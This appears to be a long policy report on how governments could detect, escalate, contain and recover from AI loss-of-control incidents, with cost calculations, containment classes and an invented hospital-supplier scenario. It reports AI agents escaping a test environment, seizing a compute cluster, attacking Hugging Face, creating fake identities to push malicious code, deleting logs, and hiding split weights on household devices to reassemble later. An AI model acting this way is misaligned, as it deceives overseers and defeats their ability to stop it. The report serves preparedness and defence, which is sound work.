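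Tests shortly before release come too late for this period. IST's warning levels also fit it poorly because they separate research from real use, and a model that writes its developer's code every day is arguably in both. In its 2025 agenda, AISI said it wanted to study loss of control inside AI companies, including whether a model could insert weaknesses into a developer's code without human reviewers noticing. By July 2026, AISI was also testing developers' internal monitoring systems. Such testing is useful because the Hugging Face case suggests that a developer may not know what its agents are doing.

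A reporting duty is the easiest remedy. It applies to every developer in the jurisdiction, including those that would not voluntarily admit inspectors, and it gives officials a legal reason to ask questions. California already requires developers to report critical safety incidents. But a company can report only incidents it has noticed, and only after they happen. Officials would get earlier warning if developers also had to report when they start using a new model internally, what permissions it has and how it is monitored. Participants in the Canadian workshop wanted incident reporting modelled on aviation, with "safe harbour" provisions that protect those who report from some of the legal consequences. Without that protection, companies have a reason to define incidents narrowly.

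Whistleblower protection helps when managers know of a danger and keep quiet. An engineer can reveal something that mandatory reports don't cover, such as a decision to ignore the monitoring team. But a government cannot count on such disclosures, because they depend on someone having seen the problem, understood it and been willing to risk a career. Whoever receives a disclosure also needs enough technical knowledge to tell a serious warning from a workplace dispute, and somewhere secure to keep trade secrets.

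Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside the company with access to its models and logs. They can look at behaviour before it becomes an incident, and they may find things the company has missed. They are also scarce and expensive. After a year among the staff, they may come to share the company's view of what is normal. If their contract requires the company's permission to talk to the government, they improve the company's safety but give the state no warning. AISI's work with Anthropic and OpenAI has been voluntary, so a company could end it.

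Embedded evaluators with a right to report directly to the government look like the best option for early warning, at least at the few companies with the most capable models. But a reporting duty should come first, because it is quicker to set up and covers every company. Whistleblower protection is mainly a check on the other two, for cases where a company has misled its evaluators or left something out of its reports.

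### The Canadian exercise

Governments can also work through future scenarios to find gaps in their warning systems. On 26 March 2025, the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa. About 30 people took part, including security and intelligence officials and people from AI research and industry. They received a background paper in advance, and their remarks were not for attribution.

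The organisers built the scenarios from three uncertainties about AI in 2030. Progress could follow any of five paths, from a stall to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. People might or might not be able to control the systems, and there could be many leading developers, two or one. This gives 30 combinations, of which Cass-Beggs and da Mota describe five. They favoured extreme and neglected cases over likely ones:

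- **AI Stall:** AI hardly improves and becomes easier to control, but its use spreads widely.
- **Precarious Precipice:** AI outperforms people at many tasks and may be one breakthrough away from matching them at all of them.
- **Hypercompetition:** two or more rival companies or states control superintelligent systems.
- **Hyperpower:** a single company or state controls the only superintelligence.
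- **Rogue ASI:** nobody can control one or more artificial superintelligences.

Loss of control appears in two of these. In Precarious Precipice, people gradually hand AI so many decisions that humans no longer matter to the economy or to politics, and participants also worried about AI agents colluding. In Rogue ASI, the system pretends to cooperate until it no longer needs people. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think that by then it would probably be too late to stop it, so they put prevention well ahead of detection and emergency response.

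Participants called for international monitoring of AI capabilities, with concrete measures and agreed responses for when a measure crosses a threshold. They also proposed a government office for advanced AI, and suggested designating some AI laboratories as critical infrastructure so that those laboratories could share security information with the state. One participant asked which objective measures and milestones to use, but the workshop did not produce a list. IST published indicators the following year that partly answer this question.

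Workshop participants discussed possible futures, but did not have to decide how to respond to an ambiguous report. The workshop also did not test whether a warning would reach the right person in time. Its scenarios range from gradual dependence on AI to a superintelligence that is probably unstoppable. They include little about a system that has escaped but that people could still contain, which is where a warning system could help most. A second exercise could start with such an escape and give participants incomplete information and an hour to decide what to do.

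### One indicator, from observation to decision

Unauthorised resource acquisition is a good indicator to follow through the chain because it leaves traces outside the AI system. Suppose a developer's AI agent opens an account with an outside cloud provider and rents computers. Officials have agreed beforehand that this counts as a warning sign if no named employee approved it. The developer's monitoring software or the cloud provider's billing system detects it, and under a reporting rule, the alert goes to a government duty officer.

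The duty officer then has to judge it. An engineer may have approved the account and forgotten to record it, a test may have been set up badly, or a human hacker may be using the agent's password. The officer asks the developer who authorised the account, whether any model weights have left its systems, and whether the agent has deleted its logs. Deleted logs would be a second indicator and make an innocent explanation less likely. In AISI's 2025 results, models were good at getting computing power but bad at keeping it, so this sign would probably appear early, while there was still time to act. It might also appear often without leading to anything.

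Suppose that freezing the agent and its accounts unnecessarily costs C = $1 million in lost work, and that a missed escape costs L = $1.4 billion, the level at which Stix and colleagues begin to speak of loss of control. If p is the probability that the alert is real, freezing is worthwhile when p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L), which here is about 1 in 1,400. Shutting down a large data centre at a cost of $500 million would require a probability of about 26%. The official who can order a freeze therefore needs much less evidence than the one who can order a shutdown.

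Real escapes would be rare, so most alerts would be false even with good monitoring. If one agent task in 100,000 is a real escape attempt, and the monitoring catches 99% of real attempts but flags 1% of harmless tasks, it will raise about 1,000 false alerts for each real one. Freezing after every alert would cost about $1 billion to prevent a loss of $1.4 billion. If a phone call to the developer clears up 95% of the false alerts, about 50 remain, and the freezes cost about $50 million.

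These sums leave out some harms from both false alarms and missed escapes. After dozens of false alarms, officials stop taking alerts seriously and companies start to resent reporting them. Freezing an agent that a hospital relies on may harm patients. A missed escape could leave copies on machines that nobody knows about, and in the extreme case the loss of control would be permanent, which no dollar figure would describe. That is a reason to act on weak evidence when the action does little harm and can be reversed, but it does not justify shutting down a data centre at every alert, which would cause certain harm each time.

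The duty officer also needs to know whom to call and what that person may order. A government can settle this in advance with a triggered commitment, a promise to act when a stated event occurs. The commitment could require the developer to freeze the agent within minutes and keep its logs, and a named official to decide within an hour whether to warn other developers and cloud providers. If an agent can copy itself faster than people can respond, the freeze has to be automatic, and the official decides only when to lift it.

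## What should a government have ready for a loss-of-control emergency?

Once an alert looks real, the duty officer has to find out what is happening, who can stop it, and who has the authority to order them to. The response has six steps: detection, verification, escalation (passing the incident to people with more authority), containment, removal of the threat, and recovery. A government should decide in advance who takes each step, under what authority, and how fast. The steps will overlap, because officials often have to start containing something before they know what it is.

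### What the early studies found

Before the breaches of 2026, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil et al., 2024) examined how well the US federal government could detect and respond to AI threats that leave little time to act. It used three scenarios: loss of control, the theft of an AI model, and the creation of a biological weapon. Its approach came from counter-terrorism, cybersecurity and pandemic planning, where experts prepare for threats without knowing their exact form or timing. It proposed putting auditors inside AI companies and creating emergency response units. The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, notes that California, New York and the EU now require developers to report incidents, but that no US federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold.

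The British government commissioned a study from RAND, according to the House of Lords Library, and RAND published it in July 2025 after peer review. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) defines loss of control as a situation in which human oversight fails to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic results. This definition is looser than the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* because it does not depend on how hard it would be to regain control.

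Somani and colleagues found gaps in detection, escalation and containment. Experts do not agree on which capabilities could lead to loss of control, how safeguards would interact with them, or what the best warning signs are. Detection relies mainly on developers' own tests and monitoring, with few independent checks, and is harder for open-source models, which people can modify with little oversight. Developers' safety frameworks treat escalation inconsistently, and no clear threshold defines when an incident should trigger an emergency response. Firewalls and malware detection are essential for containment but may not be enough, and containment may fail altogether if a system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

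Somani and colleagues recommend that governments agree with developers on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. They also want governments to share more information, including about who has large amounts of computing power, to protect whistleblowers, to strengthen the security of model weights, and to consider making developers report risks and incidents. They say developers should write clear escalation protocols, practise them regularly, and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. They also say researchers should improve benchmarks and containment methods and help build safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

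The recommendations leave most escalation and containment to developers. That makes sense while developers can still switch their systems off, but the attack on Hugging Face showed that a developer may not know for days that its agents are responsible for an attack. The recommendations also do not specify what a minister could do if a developer refused to cooperate.

### Detection and verification

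The victim may well be the first to notice an incident, as Hugging Face was, so a reporting duty should cover operators of hospitals, networks and data centres as well as developers. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats to national security posed by AI systems* (2025) has a good rule for what developers should report. A developer would write a "national security case" before releasing a system, and would later have to report any event that weakened a claim in that case. The company could not then dismiss an escape just because it had done no damage.

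The same proposal gives the developer up to 24 hours after discovering an incident to notify a government agency, which would then coordinate emergency containment if necessary. This is too slow for a system that can copy itself. If the number of copies doubled every hour, one copy would become almost 17 million in a day. That is an extreme case, but phoning the agency within an hour and sending a written report the next day would take a company very little effort.

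The national cyber agency and the AI testing institute should handle verification, with the developer's help, and have a first answer within an hour or two. They need to establish whether an AI agent is involved at all, which is not always obvious. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reported that agents in an AISI test had tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and had created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer could easily have mistaken these identities for several impatient people.

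If an agent is involved, officials have to find out whose it is and whether its operator can still stop it. They don't have to decide whether it has "gone rogue" before they freeze its accounts, though that question matters for the later investigation. Experts interviewed by Scientific American disagreed about it even after the summer's incidents. One of them, Mitchell, argued that agents built to hack had simply hacked, and that the phrase "gone rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incidents. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, was more concerned about the routes the agents had chosen.

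Verification will often depend on what the developer says. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes crisis exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members whose government had backed a fictional AI model that criminals were using for cyberattacks. The officials had no reliable way to assess the model's risks themselves, so they relied on what its developer chose to tell them. The scenario was misuse, in which the developer still controls its own systems. In a loss of control, even an honest developer may not know what risks the model poses.

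### Escalation

The officials in these exercises also spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis when they could have been responding to it. Afterwards they wanted thresholds agreed in advance. Somani and colleagues had identified the lack of such thresholds a year earlier.

The Institute for Security and Technology's (IST) warning levels are a possible starting point for an emergency trigger. IST's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) put three of the summer's incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2, which covers isolated incidents in real use. But the lower levels mainly measure how common the behaviour has become across many systems, and a duty officer dealing with a single agent needs a trigger based on what that agent has done.

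Three triggers would cover most cases. If an agent keeps running after its operator tries to stop it, the duty officer calls the responsible minister. If it has reached a hospital, power station or water company, the ministry in charge of that service joins the response. If it has copied model weights to outside machines, the government warns other countries, because the copies may already be abroad.

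The more harm a measure could do, the more senior the official who authorises it should be. A duty officer could order a short, reversible freeze of one agent, a minister could restrict a data centre, and only the head of government could interrupt national infrastructure. If a minister does not answer within 15 minutes, the decision should pass to a named deputy. Gruetzemacher suggests that a protocol may need to default to even the most drastic measures if nobody can reach the people in charge of infrastructure. This seems dangerous, because an ordinary telephone failure could then help cause a blackout. A safer default would cover only measures that officials can undo within hours.

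Ministers and senior officials also need practice. RAND runs a series of exercises called Day After AGI (artificial general intelligence), which simulate a meeting of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee. Participants recommend a response to a crisis caused by frontier AI. Such an exercise can show whether leaders would understand the choice they faced, but not whether engineers could carry out their decision.

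### Containment

How to contain an AI system depends partly on whether it is resisting. Gruetzemacher divides losses of control into accidental ones, which arise from how systems interact, and adversarial ones, in which a system works against human control. Accidental incidents call for circuit breakers, which trip automatically and are quick to reset, like the emergency shutdown of a nuclear reactor. Adversarial incidents call for graduated escalation, in which people authorise increasingly strong measures and keep each in place until they verify that the threat is gone.

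Gruetzemacher then sorts both kinds into three classes, according to how much disruption the incident justifies:

| Class | Disruption | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | At most a single data centre | Closer monitoring, isolation of the system, use of AI against it | Automatic kill switches, isolated software environments, points where a human must approve |
| 1 | Significant restrictions on infrastructure | Dividing or cutting networks, denying computing power, an international response | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, dividing national networks, controls on computing power |
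| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure | Shutting down power and production | Shutdowns in several countries at once, cutting links across borders |

If the attack on Hugging Face counted as loss of control at all, it would belong in Class 0, because OpenAI could stop its own agents. Gruetzemacher expects a sudden jump from there to Class 1, since a system that has spread beyond one data centre has probably spread beyond two or three. The best time to act is therefore what he calls the "self-exfiltration window", when a capable system has just escaped but still depends on machines that people can identify. Any power to order a quick freeze should be designed for this short period.

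He suggests that a class of measures becomes justified once the incident has done roughly more damage than the measures would. This rule discourages overreaction but, like Stix and colleagues' dollar threshold, it counts only past damage. Suppose an escaped agent has caused $5 million of damage and has a 10% chance of causing $10 billion more if nobody stops it. The expected future loss is $1 billion. If disconnecting a group of data centres has a 50% chance of stopping the agent, it would prevent an expected $500 million of damage. If disconnection costs $200 million a day, it is worthwhile for up to two and a half days. Officials would wait if they counted only past damage, and they might keep the data centres offline for too long if they ignored the daily cost.

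Officials may not know at first whether they face an accident or an adversarial system, and Gruetzemacher acknowledges that he does not explain how to tell them apart. If they mistake an adversarial system for an accident, they may reset the circuit breaker and let the system continue. The opposite mistake keeps services offline unnecessarily. For a single agent, it is probably best to assume resistance until the logs show otherwise, because a longer freeze does little harm. A long shutdown of a national network is much more harmful, so officials would need some evidence of resistance before assuming it.

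Circuit breakers also need to fail safely. In Gruetzemacher's design, the AI system is disconnected if the breaker stops working. This is sensible for trading agents. For an AI system that controls drug pumps, disconnecting it is safe only if nurses can take over at once, so someone has to check that they can before installing the breaker.

Class 2 measures would probably disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. Gruetzemacher wants extremely high confidence and approval from the highest political authority before anyone orders them, but concedes that such confidence may be impossible to get quickly. A government could reasonably decide who may order these measures long before it builds the means to carry them out.

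The framework is an untested conceptual proposal. Gruetzemacher describes it as preliminary, with blurred boundaries between the classes, and says it would need much more work before it could be used. The division into accidental and adversarial incidents is still useful for planning. It lets a government install circuit breakers now, with fairly little political difficulty, while it debates who should have the power to shut down a network.

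### Removing the threat and recovering

Containment stops a system from acting, but a surviving copy may start up again once the network is back. Gruetzemacher describes a scenario in which an AI system has split its weights between thousands of household devices and left a small program to follow the news. When the authorities seem to be relaxing their restrictions, the program puts the system back together. The reassembled system would run very slowly, and it would first have needed access to all those devices. This is far beyond what AISI's 2025 tests showed. For now, removal mostly means familiar cyber work, such as changing passwords, closing accounts and rebuilding computers from clean backups.

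The owners of the affected machines would do most of this work, with the cyber agency's help, and it could take days or weeks. The developer has to tell them what to look for, and everyone has to save logs before wiping anything. Owners can clean their own machines without special permission. If copies may be on home computers or on the systems of a company that refuses to help, officials need legal power to inspect those machines, probably with a judge's approval.

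For accidental incidents, Gruetzemacher recommends restarting the systems in a limited "safe mode" while engineers check them. For adversarial ones, he discusses RAND researcher Vermeer's idea of building an AI system to find and destroy the escaped one. This second system would probably have to be as unconstrained as its target, so the government might end up with two systems it could not control. The surest method is to replace the affected hardware or leave the restrictions in place indefinitely, but Gruetzemacher thinks governments are unlikely to do either unless the damage is close to existential.

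Recovery begins when someone decides it is safe to reconnect. The AI institute and the cyber agency should say in writing what they have checked and what they could not, and the minister who ordered the restrictions should decide whether to lift them. Otherwise, companies losing money will press for an early restart, and officials afraid of blame will resist any restart. Gruetzemacher would restore government, digital infrastructure, finance and supply chains first. He also thinks a recovery has partly failed if it concentrates power or leaves people less able to change course later.

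### The powers a government would need

Many of these steps assume that officials can give orders. In September 2025, a report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found that the British government lacked the powers to intervene in an AI crisis, and that safeguards based largely on companies' voluntary commitments were "imperfect and fragile", according to *Preparing for AI Emergencies* by Nathan Gevao of the law firm Burges Salmon. Tommy Shaffer Shane, who wrote the Centre's report, told TIME that officials might have to rely on laws 20 or 50 years old that were not written with AI in mind. He said officials who needed to act within hours might pull levers and find "that they're not really attached to anything".

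The centre made 34 proposals for a British AI bill. They would let ministers in an emergency demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and, if necessary, restrict access to their models. Companies would have to report serious incidents, and officials would hold regular exercises with leading AI companies. The proposals have four objectives (anticipation, prevention, preparation and response) and are modelled on Britain's approach to biological security. Shaffer Shane described the approach as accepting that dangerous models will be more widely used than one would like, and preparing for the consequences.

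Computer Weekly reported on plans, supported by 11 MPs but not endorsed by the government, to let the Secretary of State directly shut down AI systems or data centres that pose a significant risk. A proposed amendment published by the campaign group ControlAI would allow regulations under which ministers could close premises, turn off systems, or take "any other action necessary" to control the risk. Ministers could use these powers if they reasonably believed that someone had broken, or might be about to break, a requirement in other regulations. They might be unable to use them in an emergency unless those requirements were already in place.

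Mason argues in *Designing the 21st Century Wartime State* that the British government could not have designed or carried out its War Book of 1939, the plan for putting the country on a war footing, without existing emergency powers and a series of War Books going back to 1911. A government that waits for an AI emergency before writing its emergency law will have to pass it in a hurry and in fear.

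But emergency powers prepared in advance can also be abused. A minister could declare an emergency to punish a company that had criticised the government, or to cut off an AI service that protesters were using. The phrase "any other action necessary" would leave courts with little to enforce. The amendment does require ministers to give the operator written notice and reasons as soon as reasonably practicable. Stronger safeguards would include a narrow definition of an emergency, a shutdown order that expires after, say, 72 hours unless a judge renews it, a report to Parliament, and compensation for companies that the government shut down by mistake. A rival could also fake an incident to get a competitor's model taken offline, and a hacker who gained access to a central off switch could use it to disable hospitals.

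A shutdown can also do more harm than the incident, even when everyone acts honestly. If a hospital uses an AI model to read scans, turning off the model to stop an agent may delay treatment for more patients than the agent would have harmed. Ministers should therefore have several limited powers and use the mildest one that would work. Ordering a company to block one agent's accounts is a much smaller step than closing a data centre that serves thousands of customers. Hospitals also need a way to keep working if any particular model is unavailable, since this can happen for other reasons, as with the withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026.

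There is a strong case for giving a government powers to demand information and to freeze a particular AI agent, because these do little damage and are easy to reverse. A general power to close data centres is harder to justify until the government has shown in exercises that it can use the smaller powers competently.

### A hospital supplier at two in the morning

Suppose that a country has an AI testing institute but no frontier developer. One of its companies supplies dialysis equipment to most of its public hospitals. On a Saturday night, an agent belonging to a foreign developer gets into the supplier's network. The times and roles below are invented, and show how the response might go if the government had prepared well:

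| Time | Who acts | What they do | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | Supplier's night security manager | Sees an unknown account creating log-ins very fast, and disconnects the server | The supplier owns the server |
| 02:25 | Supplier's night security manager | Calls the cyber agency's duty officer | Legal duty to report |
| 02:45 | AI institute's on-call engineer | Finds signs of an AI agent and asks every frontier developer whether it is theirs | Voluntary agreements |
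| 03:20 | Developer's emergency contact | Recognises the agent, freezes it and saves its logs | The developer runs the agent |
| 03:40 | Cyber agency's duty officer | Sees the same activity from an account that the developer does not recognise, and calls the technology minister and the health ministry | Trigger: the agent is active after its operator tried to stop it |
| 04:00 | Health ministry's duty director | Tells hospitals to cut their links to the supplier and order by telephone | Existing control of public hospitals |
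| 04:15 | Technology minister | Orders domestic cloud companies to block the agent's accounts | New emergency power |
| 04:20 | Foreign ministry's duty officer | Asks the developer's government to get a cloud provider there to close the unknown account | None, because this is a request |
| 06:30 | Foreign cloud provider | Closes the account | Its contract with the customer, or an order from its own government |

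Hospitals stay connected to the supplier for an hour and 50 minutes after the first sign of trouble. Most of that time is spent finding out what the agent is, which the hospitals don't need to know before they disconnect. The plan would be better if the supplier had to warn its customers at 02:25, when it calls the cyber agency.

After 06:30, the supplier rebuilds its computers from backups made before the break-in, while the AI institute uses the developer's logs to find every machine that the agent reached. Suppose this work takes five days. If the hospitals hold three days' stock and telephone orders bring in half the usual deliveries, the stock will last six days. If telephone orders bring in only a third, it will last four and a half days, and the health ministry will have to choose between rationing and reconnecting a network that may still contain the agent. The ministry can avoid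 that choice only by arranging larger stocks or better manual ordering beforehand.

The country can disconnect the supplier, protect the hospitals and give orders to domestic cloud companies without foreign help. But it needs the foreign developer to identify and freeze the agent and hand over the logs, and it needs a foreign company or government to close the second account. If nobody abroad answers, officials can still block the known addresses at home, but they won't know how many other copies exist.

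An emergency would be harder to handle with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The second part of the European exercises introduced an open-weight model as capable as the first model, and officials lost the leverage they'd had over the original developer. In the hospital case, the company that trained such a model could help explain its behaviour but could not switch off a copy running on someone else's computers.

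A domestic law does little to change a country's dependence on foreign AI. Mark Boost, the head of the British cloud company Civo, welcomed proposals in the House of Lords for a kill switch but said they solved only half of the national security problem, ITPro reported. His company would benefit if Britain relied less on foreign technology, but he is right that ministers cannot switch off a data centre in another country. As customers, governments have some leverage over foreign developers. Shamir and colleagues suggest using public funding and procurement to obtain more information. A health ministry could also refuse to buy AI systems from a developer that has no emergency contact.

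The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, has suggested that governments agree to set up matching off switches in their countries, so that they could quickly shut down AI systems that had escaped control. The Center also proposes making cloud providers legally liable for escaped AI systems running on their hardware, which would give the provider in the hospital case a reason to act before 06:30.

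Chatham House, a British think tank, recommends negotiating crisis agreements in advance and leaving disputes about enforcement, burden-sharing and limits on sovereignty until governments decide whether to bring the agreements into force. It also suggests extending the crisis arrangements of existing bodies, such as the Financial Stability Board, which could handle financial shocks caused by AI. Drafting agreements in advance would save time, since the officials in the European exercises found international negotiation too slow during a crisis. But if enforcement is left until later, the foreign ministry still won't know at 04:20 whether the other government will order the provider to act.

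A smaller agreement would be easier to reach and would cover much of the hospital case. Each government with frontier developers would run a 24-hour telephone line, find out within an hour whether an agent belonged to one of its companies, and have the company preserve the logs. In return, a country without such developers would share what it learned from the affected machines, which the developer would need to find other copies of the agent.

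## What can a government do beforehand to make loss of control less likely and less harmful?

In the hospital example, stocks and telephone ordering determined how long the dialysis supplies lasted, and someone had to arrange both before the emergency. Other defences also have to be in place early. The cheapest limit what an AI system can access, and the most disputed would slow AI development.

### Limits on what AI systems can reach

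Because researchers disagree about which capabilities could lead to loss of control, Stix and colleagues propose that governments and operators act on three things outside the model: deployment context, affordances and permissions. The deployment context is where people use the system and what for. Affordances are the connections and resources through which the system can affect the world, such as internet access. Permissions are what the operator authorises the system to do with those affordances.

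Stix and colleagues count critical infrastructure as a high-stakes context because a malfunction there could do severe harm and spread before anyone could stop it. The electricity company that lets AI agents adjust its network is working in such a context, but the danger also depends on what each agent does. An agent that drafts the maintenance schedule is much less dangerous than one that operates switches in the same control room. Before letting an agent operate switches, the company would work out what else would fail if the agent malfunctioned, such as water pumps and phone masts. It might then decide not to use an agent for this job.

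If the company goes ahead, the agent needs sensor readings and a connection to the substations. It does not need the internet, because the company can send it weather forecasts over a one-way link. It also does not need to open cloud accounts, which would let it obtain more computing power. The agent could shift load between lines within set limits, but an engineer would have to approve any disconnection of a whole district. The company would repeat these checks whenever it changed the model.

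The main drawback is that the agent becomes less useful. If it asks for approval 200 times a day and each request takes an engineer five minutes, approvals take almost 17 hours of staff time a day. Managers will be tempted to widen the limits so that the agent asks less often. Stix and colleagues expect this pressure to grow as AI systems improve, and they warn that future systems may also talk people into granting more access.

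The possible damage is far larger than the cost of the engineers' time. Stix and colleagues consider a scenario in which AI systems take over power stations and cause long blackouts, and assume that 5% to 15% of electricity demand in the EU and the US goes unmet for three months. At $10,000 to $15,000 per lost megawatt-hour, the damage would be between $0.82 trillion and $3.69 trillion. (Their paper mistakenly gives the lower figure as $0.82 billion.) These estimates do not account for how likely such a blackout is.

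Giving each user or program only the access it needs is an old rule in computer security, but nobody has shown how much it reduces the risk of losing control of AI. It works only if the agent cannot get around the limits. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also broke out of their test environment and took over one of OpenAI's computing clusters, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. The electricity company should therefore prefer physical limits, such as a missing cable, to settings that an agent might change.

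Stix and colleagues doubt that such limits will hold for ever. They expect society to reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI system has enough ability and access to cause a loss of control once something triggers it. The trigger could be an unforeseen malfunction, even in a system that shared its developer's aims. Some early GPT models, for example, explained the word "distribute" when users asked about one rare string of letters. Stix and colleagues conclude that, unless the chance of a trigger is zero, society should assume that loss of control will eventually follow. Limits that only lower the yearly chance are still worth having, because they could delay a loss of control for a very long time. A 1% chance each year adds up to about 40% over 50 years, while a 0.01% chance adds up to 0.5%.

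### Manual fallbacks and separable networks

If the limits fail, the electricity company has to disconnect its agents, which is safe only if it can manage without them. A manual fallback lets engineers run the network by telephone and hand-operated switches. If the network is separable, they can also isolate one district and run it on its own power, so that stopping an agent there does not black out the rest.

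Besides reducing the harm, these preparations make a shutdown easier to authorise. In the earlier calculation, closing a data centre at a cost of $500 million required about a 26% chance of a real escape. If the hospitals and power companies that use the data centre could carry on without it, and closing it cost only $50 million, a 3.4% chance would be enough, so an official could act earlier and on weaker evidence. Gruetzemacher notes that this benefit does not apply to automatic circuit breakers, because nobody has to authorise them.

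Engineers also need to practise the fallback. If they never run a network by hand, they will probably get worse at it, as the doctors with AI support got worse at finding tumours. Switching off the agents for one day a month would lose the company about 3% of whatever they save. Separable networks cost more, since each part needs its own generators.

Gruetzemacher gives no cost figures for these measures and no data on how well fallbacks have worked. He would start with food because researchers have already studied how to feed people after a global catastrophe, though he says no state has acted on their findings. Food stocks and practised engineers would also help in a flood or a war, so the case for them does not depend on AI.

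### From "impossible" to "extremely costly"

Gruetzemacher also makes the more ambitious claim that engineers could change conditions in advance to make regaining control possible, though extremely costly, in scenarios where it would otherwise be impossible. Experts would first list everything people need to regain control, and engineers would then secure each item. The engineers would rely on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get around, so they would not have to outwit a superintelligence.

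One of his examples is a robot that stops working unless equipment under human control regularly sends it a cryptographic authorisation, which the robot's hardware checks. Another is a power supply that people can shut down by hand but restart only with two people's physical authorisation. An AI system that could hack any computer would still have to deceive or bribe both people. If each had a 30% chance of refusing, the system would succeed at one power station 49% of the time, but at every one of five stations less than 3% of the time.

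That calculation assumes the ten people decide independently. A very persuasive system might find an argument that worked on all of them, and Gruetzemacher concedes that his engineering measures deal poorly with persuasion. The measures also have to close every route to permanent control. If a system has 20 routes, and engineers have an independent 95% chance of closing each one, the chance that they close them all is 36%. Gruetzemacher also assumes that today's secure systems would withstand a superintelligence. He says many of the measures may achieve little unless most countries adopt them.

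So engineers could probably move some scenarios out of the "impossible" class, but nobody could be sure they had moved them all. The argument is perhaps strongest for passive loss of control, which Gruetzemacher himself treats as a matter for circuit breakers. When a country cannot switch off its AI systems because it no longer knows how to function without them, a practised fallback removes much of the problem.

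Gruetzemacher also hopes that better defences would deter an AI system from attempting a takeover. Deterrence could work only on a system that plans ahead, and such a system might just delay its attempt. He acknowledges that a system expecting its developer to replace it soon might take the risk anyway.

### What research money can buy

A government can also pay for research on alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) divides the problem of control into tame and wicked parts. Making current models follow instructions is tame, because researchers can tell when they have succeeded. Steering a population of rapidly improving AI systems is wicked, because each solution may create new difficulties. A grant recipient can reasonably promise results on the tame part, but only staff and experiments on the wicked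 part, because no one can say when that work will be finished.

IFP wants CAISI, the US testing body, to contract directly with developers and subsidise computing power for their alignment teams. These contracts should require alignment work beyond what the company already does. Otherwise, the company could use the subsidy to fund its existing alignment work and spend the money it saves on making models more capable.

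Governments that fund AI safety research may get more from buying computing power than from paying salaries. IFP describes a project on an open problem in AI safety in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers given a similar five to seven days improved it by 23%. The project covered only one problem, and researchers could measure progress on it. If governments rely on this result, AI systems will be designing safeguards for other AI systems, and someone will have to check their work.

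Verification research has a more definite product, which is a way to check what a developer or a foreign government says about its computers. IFP describes four approaches:

- Meters in a data centre record signals such as power use, from which inspectors infer what kind of work the chips are doing.
- Secure mechanisms inside the chips support claims about how the owner uses them.
- Inspectors automatically rerun a small sample of a data centre's jobs to see whether the results match.
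- A trusted AI system examines confidential records, reports only whether the owner kept the agreement, and then has its memory wiped.

Suppose a developer says that a data centre only serves customers, but 1% of its jobs are secretly training a new model. Inspectors who reran 300 randomly chosen jobs would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of the training jobs. They would catch nothing if the training took place in a data centre they did not know about, so IFP wants intelligence agencies to search satellite images and chip sales records for undeclared data centres.

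None of these methods is mature. IFP reports that, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people in the world work on technical verification. The equipment is also expensive. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a good cluster for prototypes might cost tens of millions. IFP proposes a competition in which teams run real AI work on small clusters, make mock agreements with each other, and win prizes for breaking the agreements undetected or for proving that another team cheated. This would reveal weaknesses before a government relied on the technology in a treaty.

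A government can also fund a highly secure data centre for storing and testing models. This would protect model weights from theft and make it harder for a model to escape during a test. According to IFP, RAND estimates that such a centre would cost $37–50 million as a proof of concept and $277–345 million at full scale.

### The Institute for Progress on pacing

Pacing means deliberately slowing AI development. The current debate is mostly about whether to limit the use of AI to build better AI. Fist and Khan write in *Should we pace AI self-improvement?* that frontier companies are racing to automate their own research but seem increasingly worried about what will happen if they succeed. In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of these companies asked the US government to support an international effort to make pacing possible.

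*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), written for IFP and published in August, makes 23 recommendations. It proposes that the government plan in advance how to pace automated AI research. The government would specify which kinds of this research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds. If a company crossed one, the government would encourage it to move researchers and computing power from that work to making AI safer, strengthening society's defences, or spreading existing AI more widely. Under this plan, AI could still improve much faster than it does today.

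A threshold would have to be something officials can measure. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 skilled forecasters, asked about AI progress becoming more than three times as fast, so that every year brought as much improvement as the previous three. IFP leaves the task of setting thresholds to CAISI.

For now, IFP recommends only preparations, which have to pass five tests:

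- The measure targets only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- It slows the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- It costs little, or brings clear benefits, even if the risks turn out to be unlikely.
- It does not systematically put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- It does not create a regulatory system that someone is likely to misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

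The 23 recommendations fall into seven areas:

| Area | What IFP recommends | How it could help against loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Companies publish data on automated research; Congress requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers | Officials learn about risky work inside companies |
| State capacity | At least $84 million a year for CAISI, with staff inside companies; clear roles for agencies; better intelligence on foreign AI | Someone in government can judge the information |
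| Risk management | CAISI writes guidelines with thresholds and levels of human oversight | Companies know in advance when to change course |
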